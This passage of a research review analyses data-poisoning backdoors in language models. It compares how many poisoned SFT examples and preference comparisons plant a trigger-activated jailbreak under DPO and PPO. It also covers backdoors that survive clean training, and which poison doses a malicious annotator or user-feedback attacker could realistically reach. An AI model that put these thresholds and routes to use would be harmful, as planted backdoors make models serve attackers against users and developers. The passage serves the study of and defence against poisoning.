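Some of these experiments poisoned the SFT data as well as the comparisons, which can matter more than the number of poisoned comparisons. In Sanderson's PPO runs, poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect after clean SFT. In Llama-3 8B, poisoning the same percentage produced a clear backdoor when the attacker had also poisoned about 23 of the 24,500 SFT examples.

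### A separate dose for each stage

Sanderson's team trained Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The SFT data combined 20,000 general instruction examples with 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To poison it, the researchers added the trigger sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." to some of the harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. To poison the comparisons, they added the trigger to randomly chosen prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and flipped the labels. They then trained each model for one pass with DPO or PPO, and PPO reused the poisoned prompts.

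The paper reports poisoned SFT data as a percentage of the refusals alone, so 0.5% is about 23 examples (0.09% of all the SFT data) and 2% is 90 examples (0.37%). For DPO and PPO, it reports poisoned data as a percentage of all the harmlessness comparisons, so 1% is about 425 comparisons. The percentages below follow the paper.

To measure the attack success rate, the researchers read answers to 250 held-out requests from the same source as the SFT refusals. They counted any answer that agreed to help as a success, even if it gave no instructions. They also used a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers were.

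### Poison in only one stage

Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples gave an attack success rate above 90% after SFT, while the rate without the trigger stayed near zero. Clean preference training then reduced the attack success rate to near zero in all four models, both with DPO starting from models with 0.5% SFT poison and with PPO starting from models with 2%. In Qwen3 1.7B, the rate was 0% after clean DPO even with 4% SFT poison.

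This is a little surprising, because no clean comparison contains the trigger and so none directly contradicts the backdoor. The refusals the policy learned on ordinary prompts must have carried over to triggered ones, which is plausible when the trigger reads like part of an ordinary request. A backdoor triggered by a made-up word such as SUDO might have survived better, but Sanderson's team deliberately used ordinary wording.

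With DPO, poisoned comparisons alone were enough for the attack to succeed. In Qwen3 1.7B, the success rate was 92.8% when 1.5% of the comparisons were poisoned and 100% at 2%. Those percentages are low for randomly chosen comparisons. Pathmanathan's team needed much higher percentages in Llama 2 7B, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* used much higher percentages with weaker results. Sanderson's team updated the whole model during DPO, which may have made the poison easier to learn, while the other two studies updated only a small set of added weights.

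Under PPO, poisoned comparisons alone had no meaningful effect even at 5%.

### Both stages under DPO

The next table shows the combinations for which the paper gives exact figures for Qwen3 1.7B. The counts follow from the dataset sizes.

| SFT poison | DPO poison | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | 0% | 180 | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% (638) | 638 | 92.8% |
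| 0% | 2% (851) | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% (23) | 1% (425) | 448 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (212) | 302 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues use these results to compare three ways an attacker could divide a poisoning budget of 1.5%, defined as the sum of the SFT and DPO poisoning percentages. Putting the whole budget into SFT fails, putting it all into DPO gives a 92.8% success rate, and splitting it into 0.5% and 1% gives 100%. The split attack also reaches a high success rate earlier in DPO training.

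However, one percentage point of poison is 45 examples in the SFT data and 425 in the DPO data. The split attack that reached 100% looks even better when measured in examples, since it used 448 poisoned examples and the DPO-only attack used 638. Counting examples also reverses another of the paper's comparisons. The paper notes that 2% SFT poison and 0.5% DPO poison reached only 60.8% despite the "greater total budget". But that attack used 302 examples, about a third fewer than the split attack, so its lower success rate may simply reflect its smaller size.

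The difference between 92.8% and 100% is 18 of the 250 test requests. That is more than chance in the choice of requests would explain, but another training run could change either figure. With 1% DPO poison, the rate reached 100% when the SFT data included 23 poisoned examples but not when it was clean, which is stronger evidence for a joint effect.

### Both stages under PPO

When 2% of the supervised fine-tuning data was poisoned, also poisoning the preference comparisons raised the attack's success rate after PPO from near zero to a high level in Llama-3 8B and the two larger Qwen3 models. The attack failed in Qwen3 1.7B, where answers with and without the trigger received nearly the same scores even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned.

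The paper also gives a grid of success rates for different combinations of SFT and reward model poison. The caption labels the grid Qwen3 1.7B, probably by mistake, because the paper describes successful attacks in the grid but calls that model entirely resistant. In a second grid, for Llama-3 8B, clean reward scores with and without the trigger separated only when the attacker had poisoned both stages. With 5% of the comparisons poisoned, 0.5% SFT poison was enough for a clear separation, and more SFT poison made the triggered answers more harmful.

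| Poisoned stage | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | near zero in all four models | near zero in all four models |
| Comparisons only | 100% at 2% (Qwen3 1.7B) | no meaningful effect at 5% (score grid for Llama-3 8B) |
| Both | 100% at 0.5% and 1% (Qwen3 1.7B) | works in the three larger models, fails in Qwen3 1.7B |

DPO and PPO differed most on Qwen3 1.7B. DPO planted a complete backdoor with 2% of the comparisons poisoned and clean SFT data, while PPO failed to plant one even with 10% poisoned and poisoned SFT data. But the PPO runs also used a stronger KL penalty (0.3, against 0.1 for DPO) and trained only weights added to the model.

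Sanderson's team suggests that a model needs a certain capacity before the attack works under PPO. But the attack could also fail on small models because the reward model hadn't learned the trigger, or because the policy lost the SFT backdoor early in PPO. Testing the reward model's accuracy when the trigger is present would distinguish between these explanations.

### A sum under DPO, a product under PPO

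Sanderson and colleagues call the two doses additive under DPO and complementary under PPO. The equations for the two methods suggest why.

Consider a triggered request with two possible answers, compliance and refusal. Let $p_0$ be the probability of compliance after SFT and $\Delta$ the score advantage that the comparisons give to compliance. Under DPO, this score is implicit. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the odds of two answers gives

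$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

Poisoned SFT data raises the first term on the right and poisoned comparisons raise the second, so their effects are additive on this scale. The table applies the formula with $\beta=0.1$ to two invented starting policies.

| Score advantage of compliance | Final compliance if $p_0=0.01\%$ | Final compliance if $p_0=90\%$ |
|---|---|---|
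| −2 | near zero | near zero |
| +0.5 | 1.5% | 99.9% |
| +1.5 | 99.7% | near 100% |

The three rows reproduce the pattern in the DPO experiments. Clean comparisons favor refusal strongly enough to remove even a 90% backdoor. A moderate amount of poisoned comparisons works only if the SFT data was also poisoned, and a larger amount works either way. The formula also shows why more SFT poison can't replace poisoned comparisons. Raising $p_0$ from 0.01% to 90% adds 11.4 to the first term, but raising it from 90% to 99% adds only 2.4 more, while the clean comparisons in this example subtract 20. Real training stops before it reaches the exact solution, so the percentages are only illustrative.

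PPO has the same exact solution, but in the two-answer model it moves toward it at speed $p(1-p)\Delta$. Because this is a product, the attacker needs both a policy that sometimes complies and a reward that favors compliance.

At a dose of 5%, one pass of PPO contains about 2,127 triggered prompts. If PPO sampled one answer per prompt and a clean policy complied with one triggered request in 10,000, the expected number of compliant answers to reinforce in the whole pass would be 0.2. A poisoned policy that complied 90% of the time would produce almost 2,000. With a score advantage of 2, learning would also start about 900 times faster from the poisoned policy.

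The Llama-3 results support this account. The same dose of poisoned comparisons failed after clean SFT and worked after poisoned SFT, which suggests that the reward model can learn the trigger and that the attack failed after clean SFT because of something the policy lacked. The account also fits Wang's attack on answer length, which worked after clean SFT, and Baumgärtner's 5.3% cutoff for best-of-N training.

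In the PPO experiments with 2% SFT poison, however, the policy complied with more than 90% of triggered test requests before PPO began. The poisoned reward only had to preserve a common behavior, so these experiments don't show PPO amplifying a rare one. The runs with 0.5% SFT poison may come closer to testing amplification, but interpreting them requires knowing how often those policies complied with the triggered prompts that PPO used, which came from a different dataset than the test requests.

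### Whether clean preference training removes a backdoor or hides it

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence is that the success rate rises sharply when they also poison the comparisons. But in those runs they poisoned the comparisons from the beginning of preference training, so the backdoor may never have been inactive, and the results can't show that poison reactivates it.

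The paper's three-stage experiment is a better test. Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B went through SFT, then DPO, then PPO with 5% of the reward model's comparisons poisoned. PPO did not restore the backdoor when the SFT data was poisoned but the DPO data was clean, even though the combination of SFT and reward model poison had worked in both models without the DPO stage. Clean DPO had therefore removed the backdoor or made the target answer too rare to come up during PPO. Either way, running clean DPO before PPO gives some protection against poisoned SFT data.

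A backdoor planted during DPO was more durable and lasted into PPO with the poisoned reward model. Late in training, answers with the trigger still scored clearly lower than answers without it. Splitting the earlier poison between SFT and DPO also produced a strong backdoor after PPO. These runs don't show whether a DPO backdoor would survive PPO with a clean reward model.

#### Two attackers with different triggers

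Sanderson's team also put one trigger in Llama-3 8B's SFT data and another in its preference comparisons, to simulate two independent attackers. In the DPO version, 1% of each dataset was poisoned. The policy's answers had a mean clean reward score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. With both triggers, the scores were close to those for the DPO trigger alone.

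Under PPO, with 1% SFT poison and 3% poisoned comparisons, the SFT trigger caused no measurable change and the PPO trigger almost none. A policy that has learned to comply after one phrase evidently doesn't give PPO enough compliant answers after a different one. This fits the sampling explanation, since the SFT poison should help PPO most when it raises compliance on the prompts that the poisoned reward model favors. The experiment is an imperfect control for the earlier runs, which used 5% poisoned comparisons, because a shared trigger might also have had a weaker effect at 3%.

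### The dispute over clean SFT data

Rando and Tramèr write in a footnote that their attack also works with clean SFT data, but they give no figures, and Sanderson's PPO results conflict with the claim. If the footnote is right, their 5% threshold applies whether or not the SFT data is poisoned. Otherwise, it applies only to developers who also fine-tune on poisoned answers.

The two claims could both be true, because the teams started from different kinds of policies. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned theirs on preferred answers, which are only the better of two and may still be partly harmful. Clean PPO made these SFT models' answers substantially less harmful according to a clean reward model, so the models had not been fully safe and may well have given some harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. Sanderson's models, by contrast, were trained on 4,500 explicit refusals, which probably made compliance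 much rarer.

Several other differences could also have made Sanderson's attack harder:

- Its trigger was an ordinary sentence instead of SUDO, which was far more effective than "What do you think?" in the PoisonBench experiments.
- Its strong KL penalty and small set of trainable weights may have limited how far PPO could change the policy.
- Its test requests came from the source of the SFT data, so poisoned SFT examples matched the test better than poisoned comparisons did. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO with clean SFT data reached 100% on the same kind of test.
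- It counted successes by hand, while the jailbreak study compared distributions of clean reward scores. A weak shift in scores might not appear as compliance.

The poisoned SFT data could also have helped Rando and Tramèr's attack through the reward model, because they built each reward model on an SFT model already trained on examples containing the trigger. They also used far more of this data. Poisoning 5% of the harmlessness comparisons put about 2,127 poisoned examples into SFT, compared with at most 180 in the Sanderson experiments described above. But Rando and Tramèr's examples contained answers that annotators had rejected, while Sanderson's contained full compliance.

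A direct test would repeat the original PPO experiment with 5% and 10% of the preference data poisoned, starting from both a clean and a poisoned policy. At each rate, both policies should be trained against the same poisoned reward model, built on a clean SFT model, and each setup should be repeated with several random seeds. Before PPO, the researchers should sample many answers to triggered prompts and record how often each policy complies. If the attack succeeds from the clean policy at 5%, that would confirm the footnote at the most important poisoning rate. If it fails at 5% but succeeds at 10%, the footnote would be true, but the published threshold would depend on poisoned SFT data.

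If the attack works on the clean policy, a further run could add Sanderson's 4,500 refusals to that policy's SFT data. If the attack then failed, refusal training would be the likely reason for the conflicting results. If it still worked, the next step would be to vary the trigger and the PPO settings.

### Backdoors that survive clean preference training

Fu and colleagues tested an attack that makes a policy mention a chosen entity, and compared poisoning the fine-tuning data with poisoning the preference data. The table shows the attack's average success over four entities.

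| Model | Poison in SFT | Poison in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 96.7 | 81.9 |

The models differed widely in their vulnerability to poisoned DPO, but all were highly vulnerable to poisoned SFT. Phi-2's apparent resistance was therefore specific to learning this behavior from comparisons, since it easily learned the same behavior by imitation.

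The comparison omits the dose of SFT poison and whether clean DPO followed. If it didn't, the figures, like Sanderson's success rate of more than 90% before preference training, don't measure persistence. If clean DPO did follow, the backdoors survived it almost intact. This would still be consistent with Sanderson's results, because clean harmlessness comparisons train a policy to refuse dangerous requests but do little to train it to stop mentioning Starbucks.

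Other studies also suggest that persistence depends on whether the clean data opposes the planted behavior. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the worked reasoning in fine-tuning examples. The researchers attacked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, then ran two passes of clean DPO on 10,000 comparisons of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks also fell. *Thought-Transfer* suggests that DPO weakened useful skills along with the attack because the clean reasoning conflicted with what the model had learned in fine-tuning.

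Poison can also enter before SFT, in the web text used for pretraining. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarizes a study that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of the four attacks still had measurable effects after clean SFT and DPO: they made the model produce useless output, change its stated beliefs or reveal its prompt. The fourth, jailbreaking, which safety training opposes most directly, did not persist as strongly.

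Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked a backdoor through more training stages. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, and then turned them into agents that write terminal commands. The backdoor makes the agent run an attacker's script when a file path contains a certain company name. They used only clean data for SFT, DPO and GRPO. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the malicious command, averaged over three training runs.

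| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| 1.7B | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| 4B | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is in a single attempt. For the 4B model, about half of the individual answers contained the command at each of the three stages. Results also varied between runs, from 82.5% to 97.1% for the 4B model after DPO. Still, neither DPO nor GRPO did much to remove the backdoor, while clean DPO and PPO had reduced Sanderson's to near zero.

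One likely reason is that the clean data did not train the model against associating the company name with the script. Hu and colleagues used safety comparisons for DPO and rewarded successful terminal commands in GRPO, and an agent that never writes the malicious command during GRPO can't be penalized for it. Their DPO stage was also much lighter than the one in Sanderson's experiments, with about 220 updates instead of about 2,660 and one-fifth of the learning rate. A longer DPO stage might have weakened the backdoor more.

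None of these pretraining experiments also poisoned the preference comparisons. A backdoor that survives SFT could make the model produce the answers that Sanderson's clean policies did not, giving PPO samples to reinforce, so an attacker might need fewer poisoned comparisons. Sanderson and colleagues suggest studying the interaction between pretraining and post-training poison in future work.

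## Share of the dataset or number of poisoned comparisons

As a dataset grows, an attack that needs to poison 5% of it gets harder, while an attack that needs only 2,000 poisoned comparisons gets easier to hide. Studies of preference poisoning nearly always report the share poisoned, but their datasets range from about 42,500 comparisons to almost 349,000, so the same share can mean eight times as many poisoned comparisons in one study as in another.

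### The studies in common units

The same percentage of a named dataset can mean different numbers of comparisons, because papers use different parts or versions of it. Anthropic's full dataset has 160,800 comparisons, its harmlessness part has 42,537 and its helpfulness part has 43,835, so 5% can mean 8,040, 2,127 or 2,192 comparisons. PKU-SafeRLHF had about 330,000 comparisons in the version that Wang's team used and 73,907 in the one that Kusaka's team used. Percentages can also be misprinted. Rando and Tramèr at one point give 0.05% as the share for 212 poisoned comparisons, although the size of the dataset makes it 0.5%.

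The table lists the smallest amount of poisoned data that clearly affected the policy in each set-up, ordered by share of the dataset. It omits *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which poisoned 10% of Anthropic's comparisons, because that could mean anywhere from about 4,300 to 16,000 comparisons.

| Study and method | Target | Trigger | Choice of pairs | SFT poisoned | Lowest effective share | Count | Sign of success |
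|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | harmful answers | yes | selected | – | 0.5% | 212 | lower clean reward score with trigger, five passes |
| Zhang and colleagues, PPO | bold text | no | injected | – | 0.7% | 500 | bold text in 22.7% of answers, up from 0.4% |
| *GREAT*, DPO | harmful answers | yes | violent requests only | yes | 1% | 425 | about 70% of answers harmful |
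| Baumgärtner and colleagues, best-of-N, SHP | entity in chosen tone | no | injected | yes | 1% | 3,500 | rising to at least 10% of answers (8 of 12 cases) |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | harmful answers | yes | random | no | 1.5% | 638 | compliance with 92.8% of requests |
| Wang and colleagues, PPO | longer answers | no | selected | no | 3% | 9,900 | longer answer on more than half of prompts |
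| Fu and colleagues, DPO | entity | yes | random | no | 3% | 4,824 | 0.7 to 82 points more mentions, depending on model |
| Kusaka and colleagues, DPO | longer answers | no | selected | – | 3.5% | 5,628 | higher average length |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | harmful answers | yes | random | – | 4% | 1,701 | lower clean reward score with trigger, five passes |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, best-of-N, HH | entity in chosen tone | no | injected | yes | 4.6% | 2,000 | rising to at least 10% of answers (10 of 12 cases) |
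| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | harmful answers | yes | random | yes | 5% | 2,127 | lower clean reward scores with trigger |
| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO | harmful answers | yes | random | yes | 5% | 2,127 | lower clean reward scores with trigger |

The figures from Rando and Tramèr, Wang's team and Pathmanathan's team are thresholds in that a smaller amount of poisoned data had no clear effect. Most of the other figures are the smallest amounts with a published result, so the true thresholds may be lower.

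Ranking the attacks by number of poisoned comparisons instead of by share changes the order considerably. The two PPO jailbreak attacks have the highest share in the table, but four attacks with lower shares used more poisoned comparisons. Wang's length attack is in the middle by share but has by far the highest count, more than four times that of the jailbreak attacks. Baumgärtner's SHP attack poisoned a smaller share of its dataset than the HH attack did (1% compared with 4.6%) but more pairs (3,500 compared with 2,000).

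Ranking the studies by number of poisoned comparisons is also biased, because researchers choose how much to poison in round percentages. The smallest share that Wang's team tried, 1%, contained 3,300 flipped comparisons, more than Rando and Tramèr needed. A study on a dataset of that size can't report a low count unless it tests very small shares. Counts also don't reflect how many times a model trains on each comparison. Pathmanathan's 212 poisoned comparisons were each used five times, or 1,060 times in total, while Sanderson's 638 were each used once.

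Two amounts of poisoned data in the same dataset differ by the same factor whether they are measured as shares or as counts. Pathmanathan's 0.5% and Rando and Tramèr's 5% are shares of the same harmlessness comparisons, so the counts also differ by a factor of ten.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset comes from other stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

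The attack's effect was measured by having each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the generated text. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, so the share fell by a factor of about 22 without weakening the attack.

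A second set of experiments continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that switches its output from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Each example was less effective when many were in the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

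Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to preference poisoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger follows, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. With $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, they fitted the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=0.86\;n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

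According to this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could also fit the data.

The number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant only if the training settings do too. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. On the smallest dataset, a 16-fold increase in the learning rate reduced the number needed from 90 to 20.

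Souly and colleagues tested pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but not preference training. Each of their fine-tuning datasets contained as many clean refusals of harmful requests as poisoned answers, and only the amount of unrelated, harmless data varied. Poison therefore always made up half of the examples about harmful requests. In Rando and Tramèr's successful attack it made up 5%, alongside about 40,000 clean comparisons. Souly and colleagues' experiments show that unrelated data barely weakens a backdoor, but leave open what happens when the number of refusals grows.

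Later accounts sometimes omit these limits. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, states as a general finding that how well an attack works depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the dataset.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, examined a different kind of harm, the loss of ordinary quality. They pretrained models with various shares $\varepsilon$ of corrupted tokens and measured perplexity on clean text. Compared with a clean model, it rose by roughly

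$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depended on the size of the model and the length of training. Under standard smoothness assumptions, they prove that $a$ would generally be 2 for small shares, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but influential examples in the data. This result doesn't refute a near-constant count for backdoors. Corrupted text without a trigger competes with clean text over the same predictions, so more clean text should weaken it. The experiments also compared models with matched token budgets, where the share and the count rise together.

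### Two accidental tests with comparisons

None of the preference studies in the table set out to vary the amount of clean data while holding the poisoned data fixed, but two of them used datasets of different sizes, which gives a rough test.

Wang's length attack suggests that the share of poisoned comparisons matters more than their number. The attack failed on PKU-SafeRLHF with 3,300 flips (1% of the dataset). On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, it lengthened answers by 30%, with only about 2,127 flips if the team used its default of 5%. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the share matters for flips without a trigger, because every additional clean comparison between a long and a short answer dilutes their effect. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, and a weak effect at 1% would have counted as a failure.

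Baumgärtner's reward models are a closer match. The team trained some on HH and some on SHP, with 2,000 injected pairs each in the same mix of types, and used one pass over the data and the same learning rate for all of them. SHP has eight times as many clean comparisons as HH. The table shows how often the reward models preferred the attacker's answer, averaged over six entities and two tones, before and after poisoning.

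| | HH, 1,000 pairs | HH, 2,000 pairs | SHP, 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 2.3% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Attacker's answer preferred to the original preferred one | 22.2% to 86.2% | 22.2% to 87.8% | 64.7% to 78.7% |
| Mention in the right tone preferred to one in the wrong tone | 49.7% to 57.5% | 49.7% to 91.9% | 49.3% to 83.8% |

The first comparison supports either view. With 2,000 pairs, the two datasets ended only nine points apart despite the eightfold difference in share, which would fit the count being decisive. But the preference rose by 66 points on HH and only 14 on SHP, as if the share mattered more. Neither reading is reliable, because the clean reward models started at such different preference levels. Length also helps the attacker more on HH, where the attacker's answer is longer in 77% of pairs, compared with 57% on SHP. These figures are averages, and results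 vary by about ten points between entities and tones.

The comparison of tones is more informative, because the clean reward models were close to 50% on both datasets. Here 2,000 pairs on SHP had a much larger effect than 1,000 pairs on HH, although their share was only a quarter as large, so share alone can't explain the difference. With equal counts, the result on HH was still eight points higher, which could be mild dilution on SHP or ordinary variation. The baselines also match less closely than they appear to, because the clean average on HH combines 64% for positive targets with 35% for negative ones.

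These results fit the idea that the number of poisoned comparisons matters when few clean comparisons contradict them. Few clean comparisons involve the tone in which an answer mentions Coca Cola, but nearly all involve length. The evidence is thin, though, and Baumgärtner's covers only reward models. The policy results are inconclusive because the attack on HH used a larger share of the comparisons than the attack on SHP but a smaller share of the SFT data.

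Model size could also affect how many poisoned comparisons an attack needs. Souly's team suggests that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution from their larger datasets. Baumgärtner's team trained a smaller reward model on HH with the same 2,000 poisoned pairs, and it preferred the attacker's answer in 73.6% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the larger model. On SHP, with 3,500 poisoned pairs, the smaller model was just as easy to poison.

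### Why PPO may still depend on the share

A fixed number of triggered comparisons could be enough to corrupt a reward model and still fail to change a policy under PPO. A simple model shows how. Early in training, neither network has learned that the trigger matters, so clean examples also affect how it treats triggered prompts. Suppose each poisoned example moves it toward the attacker's goal by $u$ and each clean example moves it back by $d$. With a poisoned share $s$, the average movement per example is

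$$s\,u-(1-s)\,d,$$

which is positive only if

$$\frac{s}{1-s}>\frac{d}{u}.$$

If 5% of the comparisons are poisoned, each poisoned one has to outweigh 19 clean ones, and at 0.5% it has to outweigh 199. With a larger dataset and the same share, training moves the model further but in the same direction.

In reward model training, as in DPO, poisoned comparisons that the model still misranks gain weight in the loss once it has learned the clean ones. So $d$ shrinks and $u$ grows until the poisoned comparisons can outweigh the clean ones, provided there are enough poisoned comparisons to learn from. Whether there are enough depends more on their number than on their share of the dataset.

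PPO has no such correction. If clean prompts push the policy toward refusing everything early in training, it rarely generates harmful answers that PPO could reward, so it keeps refusing. The poisoned prompts therefore have to be frequent enough to outweigh the effect of the clean ones from the start, unless poisoned SFT has already trained the policy to give the attacker's answer.

This account is untested, and the poisoned share can't be the only factor under PPO, since two passes at 3% produced a backdoor when one pass did not. That backdoor was weaker than the one produced by a single pass at 5%.

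If a developer expanded Rando and Tramèr's dataset tenfold with clean harmlessness comparisons while the attacker still supplied 2,127 poisoned ones, the poisoned share would fall from 5% to 0.5%. The 7B reward model's accuracy with the trigger should stay near 28% if reward learning depends on the count of poisoned comparisons, or rise to about 42%, the figure Rando and Tramèr measured at 0.5%, if it depends on the share. During PPO, only one prompt in 200 would contain the trigger, so the backdoor should fail if the share matters at that stage. In that case, the larger dataset would protect the policy under PPO but leave the reward model corrupted, and it would offer less protection under DPO or best-of-N selection.

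A developer might even get this protection without collecting more labels, because PPO needs only prompts, and adding clean ones would lower the share that contain the trigger. An experiment could test both ideas by holding the poisoned comparisons fixed and separately varying the number of clean comparisons for the reward model and clean prompts for PPO.

### Which doses an attacker could reach

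The number of poisoned comparisons determines how much work a malicious annotator has to do. At an assumed pace of two minutes per comparison, 212 comparisons take seven hours, 2,127 take 71 hours and 9,900 take 330 hours. The share of the dataset these make up also depends on how much work everyone else does. If all annotators do equal amounts, one of them can supply 5% of the data only in a team of 20 or fewer, and 0.5% in a team of up to 200. If workloads are uneven, the busiest annotators could supply a larger share. Rando and Tramèr say that 5% might be impractical in real scenarios.

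The lowest figure in the table, Pathmanathan's 212 comparisons, is also misleading for this attacker. Those comparisons came from a search through the whole dataset, and an annotator who labels 0.5% of the data can't search the rest. The results for random pairs, 1.5% to 5% of the dataset, are a better guide.

The share of comparisons that attackers can poison also depends on how the developer divides the work. In Anthropic's data, the same annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, so one person could insert the trigger and reverse the label. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving these tasks to different people. If the developer paired prompt writers and rankers at random, attackers who did 5% of each task would control both in only 0.25% of comparisons.

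Someone who alters a public dataset and uploads it again faces no such limit on the share. This attacker can select pairs freely but must avoid detection and get developers to use the altered copy. Datasets built from online forums might allow a subtler approach. SHP takes its preferences from Reddit votes and has about nine comparisons per prompt, so one popular reply can be the preferred answer in several of them. An attacker might therefore need far fewer than 3,500 posts to create 3,500 comparisons, though Baumgärtner's team injected its pairs directly and did not test this route.

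Even a tiny share of a very large dataset can be many items. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of images and captions, for about $60. That share is about 40,000 items, four times the highest count in the table. The method relies on changing web content after the dataset's makers have listed its address, so it doesn't carry over directly to preference datasets that store the text itself.

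Developers often combine datasets, which lowers the poisoned share of the total. If Rando and Tramèr's poisoned comparisons were mixed into a dataset of one million, their share would fall from 5% to 0.2%. But if the added comparisons were about programming or mathematics, the poisoned ones would still make up 5% of those about harmful requests. Souly's fine-tuning results suggest that such unrelated data would give little protection.

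Whether an attack needs a certain number of comparisons or a certain share of the dataset matters most when the feedback comes from users. Rando and Tramèr warn that poisoning could become a greater problem if developers automatically train on feedback from chat interfaces open to millions of untrusted people. An attacker using such an interface writes the prompts, can keep trying until the model gives a harmful answer, and may control many accounts. If users chose between two answers ten million times, an attack that needs 2,127 comparisons would have to poison about 0.02% of the choices, while one that needs 5% would have to poison 500,000. Limiting how many choices each account can contribute would make either attack harder, but with a limit of ten, the first would still be feasible with 213 accounts.
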